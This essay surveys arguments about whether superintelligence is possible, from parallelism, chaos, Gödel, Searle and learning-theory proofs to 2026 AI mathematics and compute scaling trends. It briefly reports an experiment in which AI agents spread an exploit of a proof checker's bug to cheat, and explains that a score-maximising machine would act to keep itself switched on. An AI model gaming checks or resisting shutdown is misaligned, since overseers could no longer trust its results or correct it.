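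This calculation assumes that the copies are as good as scientists. An AI counts as human-level if it matches a typical person, and a million people who can't do calculus can't do a physicist's work together. But a developer who trains one expert system can copy it as often as the hardware allows, whereas a university has to train each physicist separately over many years.

It also assumes that the work divides neatly. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of extra workers can finish it more than ten times sooner. Faster copies would shorten any thinking in that tenth, but not physical steps such as growing a cell culture. Communication also takes effort, and 200,000 workers form about 20 billion pairs who might need to talk. Human organisations handle this with layers of managers, each of whom passes on a fraction of what they know. AI systems could probably manage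 with fewer layers, because one copy could read a full report from every other copy.

Copies of the same model also tend to share its blind spots. Human groups gain a lot from specialists who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working together, beyond dividing up the work. They describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

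I would expect these costs to reduce the advantage of numbers a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

### Chaos and hard problems

Besides the limits already described (physics, logic, the pace of experiments and the effort of building things), Genewein and colleagues list incomplete knowledge and computational complexity, which most directly affect what extra thinking can achieve.

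In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that an error in measuring the system's present state grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every period τ. An initial error δ becomes δe^(t/τ) after time t. If the forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for

T = τ ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring a million times more precisely reduces δ by the same factor, which extends the forecast by τ ln(1,000,000), or about 14τ. If τ were one day, that would be about two weeks. A further millionfold improvement would add only another two weeks, and greater intelligence cannot recover information that the instruments didn't collect.

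This limits forecasts of exactly what will happen, which a superintelligence often wouldn't need. An insurer can make money without knowing which houses will burn down. A machine could also keep a system on course by correcting it repeatedly, as a cyclist does, instead of predicting its whole path in advance.

Complexity theory is about how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through a list of cities in every case, and for a long enough list even a planet-sized computer might not finish. But such results concern perfect answers to the hardest cases, and a delivery firm can use a route that is 2% too long. Likewise, chess programs can beat every human, even though no foreseeable computer will play provably perfect chess.

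Approximation doesn't always help. For example, a cryptographic key with most of its digits right won't decrypt a message. To show that a superintelligence couldn't perform a particular feat, one would need to prove that even good approximate solutions are hard to find, and theorists know much less about that than about the difficulty of finding exact solutions. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it.

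Some supposed limits were also only conjectures. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation doesn't make 3-SAT easy, since a method that takes 2^(n/log n) steps would also refute the hypothesis but would still be far too slow for large n.

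### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that machines can surpass people only in speed and memory. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. A human brain is universal in this sense, so it can think anything that an AI can, given enough time and memory, both of which technology can supply. When Patel asked him to defend this view in an interview (*David Deutsch*), Deutsch replied that if some insight required special brain hardware, that hardware would itself be only a computer, and people could add one to their own brains.

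Patel, a podcaster, pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults in one literacy survey couldn't do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked why they can't explain quantum computing if everyone can in principle explain anything. Deutsch put this down to culture and motivation, which he counts as software. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected instead that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory and must be fully reprogrammable, while a brain has limited memory and can't be fully reprogrammed. In practice, people can't understand a theory too large for anyone to hold in their head.

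Even if Deutsch is right, his argument doesn't rule out superintelligence, which is defined by performance. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand. At one operation per second, they would need about 30 million years to do what a machine running at 10^15 operations per second does in one second. They could understand every step and still be too slow to compete. Deutsch replies that people will speed up their own thinking with the same technology, but this requires brain enhancement to keep pace with computers. Engineers can now add memory to a server in minutes but have no comparable way to add it to a brain.

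Deutsch's second argument would matter more if it were correct. He thinks that training a program to meet a fixed, testable objective can't produce general intelligence, because creative thinkers choose and revise their own objectives. More computing power would then produce better tools, but never a thinker. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a possible exception at a public meeting on 24 September 2025, described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The exception was a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch accepted that this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

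### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a different obstacle. Today's models learn mostly from text, which describes the world using concepts people have already formed, such as force, gene and price. Lerchner's "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that such models can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. If so, they would be superhuman only in speed and memory, which is close to the conclusion Deutsch reaches by a different argument.

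Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. I think this shows less than it seems to, because no human who had read only those texts could have done it either. The discovery took generations of people who could also make new observations, so a fair comparison would give the model time, collaborators and a way to make new observations.

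Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) gives the philosophical argument behind the barrier. It holds that physical processes don't come divided into symbols, and that a conscious agent must divide them before anything counts as computation. But the paper is about whether machines can be conscious, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) warns against reading it as an attack on computational theories of how brains think. Someone could accept everything Lerchner says about consciousness and still expect an unconscious machine to find useful new ways of classifying things.

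There is some evidence that machines can form new concepts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recounts how researchers led by Lisa Schut extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players didn't have and taught them to grandmasters. A program not known to have experiences had therefore formed new abstractions. However, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero never had to work out what the pieces were. The result counts against the claim that computation can never produce new concepts, but it leaves open whether models trained mainly on human text do so.

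### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which makes it possible to test both doubts.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is roughly a century of continuous work for one agent. The proof also owed a lot to earlier work by the Spanish researchers Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) stresses. OpenAI corrected its announcement to acknowledge their contribution, according to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026).

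The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis depended less on human guidance. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. The result also contradicted an assumption that many researchers had built on, so the model did more than fill in the details of what experts already believed.

In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation keeps at least one line through the origin in place, though it may stretch or rotate the points on it. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that this lets mathematicians break a transformation into simpler pieces. The open question was whether every bounded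 operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. The proof passed a machine check, as Antipov reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026).

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that systems trained on human work can only repeat it. They don't refute the abstraction barrier, though, because people had already stated all three problems using existing concepts. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes exploring a conceptual space from creating a new one, and Genewein and colleagues classify AI's theorem-proving as mostly exploration. A machine would provide a decisive counterexample if it introduced a concept that mathematicians later found as fruitful as the group or the derivative.

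Deutsch's claim about understanding fits the evidence well. Researchers posted simpler versions of the 3-SAT proof within days, and people can read five pages about invariant subspaces. So far, AI has found things that people can understand but hadn't found themselves. His claim about fixed objectives looks weaker, at least as a prediction about useful discoveries, since developers train these models largely by rewarding success. But the models haven't met the test he agreed with Altman, which includes choosing the problem. Anthropic (2026) reports that a staff member told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude failed, but it drew on decades of human research to raise the proven share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

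More computing power is unusually helpful in mathematics, because a system can try millions of ideas entirely on a computer, and a proof checker can reject wrong ones with little computation. Much of programming is similar, because software can be run and tested. More computing power helps less in medicine, because a model can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but finding out whether one of them extends patients' lives can take years.

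## Are there arguments that no machine could match the human mind?

Yes, and a sound one would rule out superintelligence, because a machine that can't match people at reasoning or language can't far exceed them in almost every domain, however fast its hardware. The four best-known arguments are based on a theorem in logic, the nature of understanding, the complexity of the brain and the difficulty of learning from data. None of them shows that superintelligence is impossible, but they fail for different reasons.

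### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply to derive theorems. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system (one that never contradicts itself) with enough axioms for basic arithmetic can't prove some true statements. For any such system F, he constructed a sentence G about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

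The philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

1. Any program that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician is not equivalent to F. The same goes for every other F, so the human mind is not a program.

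The third step is weak because the mathematician can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. She may have good reasons to think so for a simple system, but here F is the system equivalent to her own reasoning. That system would be enormously complicated, and people are often wrong about whether their beliefs are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms before Bertrand Russell pointed out in a 1902 letter that the axioms led to a contradiction.

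Penrose replied that mathematicians do know that their most carefully checked methods are sound, meaning that these methods prove only true statements. He then derived a contradiction from this claim and the assumption that the mathematician is a machine. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the assumption of self-knowledge leads to a contradiction whether or not the mathematician is a machine. So the faulty assumption is that reasoners can be certain of their own soundness.

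The theorem also doesn't limit a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as Turing pointed out in 1947. People and language models both guess, make mistakes and correct them. Most logicians and philosophers reject the Lucas–Penrose argument. Gödel more cautiously concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can ever solve.

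### Penrose's appeal to new physics

If mathematicians do something that no program can do, their brains must contain a physical process that no program can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't supply one. A quantum computer may be much faster than a conventional one at some tasks, but it can't compute anything that a conventional one couldn't compute eventually.

Penrose therefore proposed a new kind of physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Penrose suggested that gravity makes superpositions collapse into a single state, and that no algorithm can reproduce this collapse. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff hypothesized that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

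This requires superpositions in the brain to last long enough to affect its signals. Tegmark, who later co-wrote the 2014 article, calculated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would last only about 10^−13 seconds, while a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues calculated 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, which is still too short without further protection from the brain's heat. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported finding none of the faint radiation that the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts. Penrose's own version doesn't predict this radiation, so the result doesn't rule it out.

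There is some evidence that microtubules play a role in consciousness. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College found that rats first given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic. But Penrose's argument depends on collapse being non-computable, and nobody has any evidence for that.

Even if Penrose is right about all of this, he has only ruled out digital computers. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026) that Penrose accepts thinking may be computation in some sense, though not the kind a Turing machine can perform. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Engineers who understood the new physics could try to build a machine that used it.

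### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an enormous rulebook. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them.

Searle argues that a program handles symbols purely by their form, whereas thoughts have meaning. His Chinese room thought experiment is supposed to show that handling symbols by their form isn't enough to produce meaning. He concludes that running a program isn't enough to have a mind.

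The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. His critics think his brain would then be running a second mind that he had no access to. Philosophers still disagree.

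The feasibility of superintelligence doesn't depend on who is right, because superintelligence is defined by performance. Searle begins his thought experiment by supposing that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so he grants the machine's performance. He also thought that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers would think too.

Searle applied the argument to the danger from intelligent machines in October 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. He held that computers have no real beliefs, desires or motives, because these require consciousness. In his view, people could program robots to kill, but a computer could not set out to destroy humanity for reasons of its own.

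This objection is about malice, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require. His argument needs a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one that scores best against some objective. If staying switched on leads to a better score, the machine will pick actions that keep it on, whether or not it feels anything. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion even though, on Searle's view, it had no wish to win.

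A lack of consciousness would make a machine less capable only if some task required consciousness. Perhaps planning in unfamiliar situations does. Conscious thought may have evolved because it was the most efficient way to do such planning, and engineers may struggle to find another. But this is an empirical guess, and the Chinese room argument does not support it. A lack of feeling would not obviously make a machine safer either, since sympathy helps keep people from harming each other.

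### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022, do deny that machines could perform as well as people. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. The computer scientist William Rapaport sets out their premises in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), and the core of them is this:

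1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, using a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to do that.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and superintelligence with it.

"Complex" has a special meaning here. The philosopher Jonathan Simon's *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists seven features that the book requires of a complex system. For example, its parts and boundaries change over time, a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its behaviour is chaotic. The weather and the stock market are standard examples.

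The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and there is little reason to accept it. Rapaport contrasts emulation with simulation, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method. For example, two programs can sort the same list in different ways. Most AI researchers only want the outputs. They don't need to match any particular person's outputs, because human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to fall within it.

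Simon makes a related point about hurricanes. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, the brain's complexity might prevent anyone from copying a particular person exactly, which would be a problem for people who hope to upload their minds, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building another system with human-level intelligence.

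Landgrebe and Smith's second argument for their conclusion is that an intelligent machine would have to cope with the many complex systems in the world around it. According to Simon, this either sets too high a standard or proves nothing. People don't predict hurricanes or market crashes very well, and their best tools for predicting hurricanes are computer models. If rough models are good enough for people, they are good enough for machines, and chaos limits the forecasts of both. Landgrebe and Smith insist that for a machine replacing people in natural environments, "inexact predictions are insufficient". But human drivers make inexact predictions all the time, and Rapaport thinks that a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than they do.

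The third premise is doubtful too. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. That is a judgement about known mathematics, and Rapaport objects that the book does not prove that other methods are impossible. He adds that one of the book's sources on complex systems describes them as algorithmic. Simon thinks that computers already run systems with the required features, such as neural networks during training, whose parameters keep changing and can be very sensitive to small differences.

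In their book, Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and they argue that machine learning can't achieve it because there is no source of adequate training examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the book came out, and models that learned from samples of text can now hold a conversation on almost any subject. Anyone who denies that this is mastery needs a test that people pass and the models fail. The book's second edition keeps the core argument, according to its entry on PhilPeople.

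### A proof about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is computation, and so that a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

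Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s contains the ones that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking one of those by luck. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. So the program only has to do slightly better than guessing, and the engineer's method only has to find such a program with a similarly small probability. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. To say that it is intractable means that no method solves it in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

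The proof compares AI-by-Learning with a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example is a string of n bits with a label, 0 or 1. There is a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. Van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of this problem from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. The comparison goes as follows:

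1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if no fast solution exists, M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI engineering is astronomically unlikely to produce anything like a human mind in the next few decades, and that the systems people build are "decoys".

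The mistake is in the second step, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. M is a method for learning human behaviour, so it is not guaranteed to work on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate. Some of those patterns look like the output of a cipher. Human behaviour is far more regular, as when a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess.

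If we replaced "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the pictures in the well-known ImageNet collection, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern, and theorists have accepted versions of this result since the 1980s.

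Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is possible, but thinks the impossibility proof would be very hard to repair. Someone repairing it would have to define human behaviour mathematically and account for the built-in assumptions of learning methods, some of which may happen to suit human behaviour. Pointing to a few unlearnable cases wouldn't be enough, because people may be unable to learn them too. For example, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key.

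The low bar in the definition also makes the conclusion hard to believe. Suppose a language model must choose the next word of an English sentence from 50,000 words, of which 100 would be natural. Random guessing would succeed about once in 500 attempts, while current models succeed most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues say that such successes won't extend to situations of real-world complexity, but this is a prediction about experiments rather than a theorem.

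### What the proof assumes

Hirahara proved that one kind of learning problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly (in polynomial time), and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Hirahara's result makes the learning problem intractable only if some problems in NP have no fast solution, even for methods that use random numbers. That assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Most theorists believe both, but nobody has proved either.

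The proof doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis doesn't affect it. But NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how quickly the work grows, or how large n has to be before the work becomes unmanageable.

Guerzhoy also argues that anyone who thinks people are purely physical should hesitate to call producing human-level minds intractable, because a physical process on Earth produced people. If the task is intractable, then either P = NP or that process was exponentially unlikely to succeed. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution never had to learn from samples of human behaviour, so it solved a different problem. That is true, but engineers don't have to solve the problem in the theorem either. AlphaZero learned chess without imitating people, and a superintelligence wouldn't need to behave like a person.

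### Can a computer simulate any physical process?

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program could do what a brain does. Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain, and denied only that the simulation would have a mind. Penrose thinks no computer could simulate a brain. He and the others disagree about whether the brain fits the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The original Church–Turing thesis, from 1936, covers only step-by-step methods that a person could follow with pencil and paper.

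If the physical thesis is true and the brain is a physical system, some program can produce the same range of behaviour as a brain. A simulation performs as well as the original when only the output matters, as with a calculator, even though it doesn't reproduce other physical effects, such as the rain from a storm.

Nobody has proved the physical thesis, but the evidence for it is good. As far as anyone knows, computers can approximate the predictions of every well-tested physical theory, given enough time and memory. Quantum events are random, so a simulation can reproduce only the odds of each outcome. That is enough for a machine to think as well as a person, since it doesn't need to predict a particular person's next thought.

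The Bekenstein bound gives another reason to accept the thesis for brains. It limits a brain to about 4 × 10^42 bits, and therefore to a finite number of distinguishable states. In principle, a finite table could list the probability of moving from each state to any other. Such a table would be impossibly large to build, and nobody has tested the bound directly. But if the bound holds, a brain cannot contain the infinite detail that many proposals for non-computable physics require.

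In theory, some physical processes are not computable. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts in a computable state and evolves into a non-computable one, but the starting wave has to be unrealistically jagged. Some solutions to Einstein's equations would let a traveller falling into a rotating black hole receive the result of an infinitely long computation, but the computer would have to run forever, and the incoming radiation would probably kill the traveller before the result arrived.

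Experiments can't fully settle the question. Suppose someone found a device that seemed to determine whether any given program would eventually stop, which no Turing machine can do. They could test it on only a finite number of programs, and an ordinary computer could have stored those answers in advance. So a non-computable process could exist without anyone being able to prove it from data alone.

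The 2014 article doesn't depend on the thesis, because the article refers to arrangements of matter and not specifically to digital computers. The brain is itself an arrangement of matter. If it relies on physics that no program can simulate, another machine could in principle rely on the same physics. Ruling out every kind of machine would require showing that the mind isn't wholly physical, or that some physical process can happen only in brains.

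## Are there enough chips, energy and data to get there?

There are probably enough chips, energy and data for several more years of fast growth. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need, so that growth may or may not be enough to build one. Growth in AI spending will probably have to slow long before anyone reaches a limit set by physics.

### Tenfold growth per year

Genewein and colleagues estimate three growth rates from the trends of the past decade.

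- Hardware: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year.
- Investment: companies spend about 2.5 times as much on computing hardware each year.
- Algorithms: developers can reach a given level of performance with about a third of the computing they needed a year earlier.

Better algorithms make the chips a company already owns as useful as a larger number of chips. Multiplying all three rates therefore gives the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms:

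1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold per year. The algorithmic rate is the least certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between just under 3 and 4. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 6, which would double the total.

Investment can't grow this fast for long. If companies spent $500 billion on AI hardware this year, 2.5-fold annual growth would raise their yearly spending to about $20 trillion in four years, nearly two-thirds of what the US economy produces in a year. If spending stayed level instead, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold per year (1.5 × 3). Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost of a given job falls by a factor of 4 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

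| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11.25 times | 2.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 17 years |

The second row may be too optimistic. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so if spending on chips stayed level, algorithmic progress would probably slow too. More capable models might also need much more computing power to run, which would use up some of the savings.

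### Dettmers's case that scaling is nearly over

Tim Dettmers, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is known for methods that let large models run on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued that this growth was about to end.

1. Moving data costs more than computing with it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but the cost of moving data rises with the square of the distance. A chip's large memory caches are slower than its small ones, even though they use the same technology, because they are farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Memory already takes up almost all of a chip's area, and extra arithmetic circuits are useless if data can't reach them in time.
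2. Chips have used up their one-off gains. GPUs, the processors that run most AI, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then manufacturers have added features that work only once, such as faster memory and numbers with fewer bits. They have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, which leaves little to remove. Better ways of connecting chips in racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.
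3. Linear progress needs exponential resources. Each equal step forward costs several times as much as the last, because new ideas mostly refine old ones. GPUs used to improve fast enough to cancel this out, and now they don't.
4. One or perhaps two years of scaling therefore remain before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

Dettmers concludes that superintelligence is a fantasy. He still takes today's systems seriously, and later wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text from his dictation. The claim in his title also depends on a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to do physical work too, and he thinks the data for training robots is too expensive to collect.

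The second step is overstated. Nvidia's B200 does nearly 20 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as its V100 from 2017, using a little over three times the power. That is between five and six times as much per watt, or about 27% more each year. The third step depends on the unit used to measure progress, and the history of chipmaking, discussed below, supports it more in some units than in others.

Dettmers also argues from biology that human intelligence has reached a physical limit set by energy, and he thinks digital computers are close to the same limits. He says a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy. Cooking let humans support larger brains, but a pregnant woman has to feed both her own brain and her baby's, and her gut couldn't absorb enough food if human brains were any bigger.

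Even if Dettmers is right about pregnancy, data centres don't depend on food for energy. The comparison would still matter if chips were far less efficient than brains. In a comment on LessWrong, Dettmers wrote that the brain has many orders of magnitude more computing power than any classical computer that will ever be designed. For that to be true, the brain would have to do far more than Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which a single B200 chip already exceeds.

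### Idle chips

Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at the company Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later in an essay summarised in the company's *Research POV* (2025). Fu pointed out that leading training runs, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that chips running finished models for users often use less than 10%. He also noted that developers had trained existing models on old hardware, so those models did not yet reflect what clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips could produce.

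Using every chip perfectly would make training five times as efficient. When effective compute is growing tenfold per year, this one-time gain equals about eight months of growth. Chips are also idle largely because they are waiting for data, which is Dettmers's first point. Fu's figures show that AI could keep improving for a while after hardware stopped improving, but they don't refute the claim that costs rise exponentially.

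### What happened in 2026

Test scores do not show the plateau that Dettmers had suggested Google's Gemini might signal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into a single capability score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored almost 159 the following March. The best score rose by about 1.6 points per month in that period, compared with 1.1 per month over the previous eight months. Each score could be off by two or three points, so the speed-up is uncertain.

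Progress continued after March. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They wrote their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for METR, which evaluates AI models.

A more direct test of scaling came two days later, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss is

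L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it gave the correct token a typical probability of e^−0.99, or 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 (40%). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) was the first to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

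*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 per year, about seven times as fast. Under the usual power law, steady growth in computing should make the yearly drop in loss shrink slightly over time, so something else must have changed.

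OpenAI may have been catching up. The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare chips at once. This fits the chart, where GPT-5.2 is barely better than GPT-4, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). If gw is right, the steep part of the curve won't last.

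Measurement error could also explain part of the change. OpenAI's test set is small, and its models don't all split text into tokens the same way, which affects the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this kind of problem explains the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it. But the general decline also appears in Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

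These results are strong evidence against a plateau but weaker evidence against Dettmers's claim about costs. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing used for training. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found more efficient ways to improve its models or used much more computing. Dettmers's deadline of one or two years also runs until December 2027.

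Even if pretraining stopped improving, other methods would continue to help. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose developers publish their parameters. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, progress would be roughly half as fast once pretraining stopped improving.

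Reinforcement learning may help more with some tasks than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, where models have no outside tools and get only five attempts to submit working code.

### Electricity for a million systems

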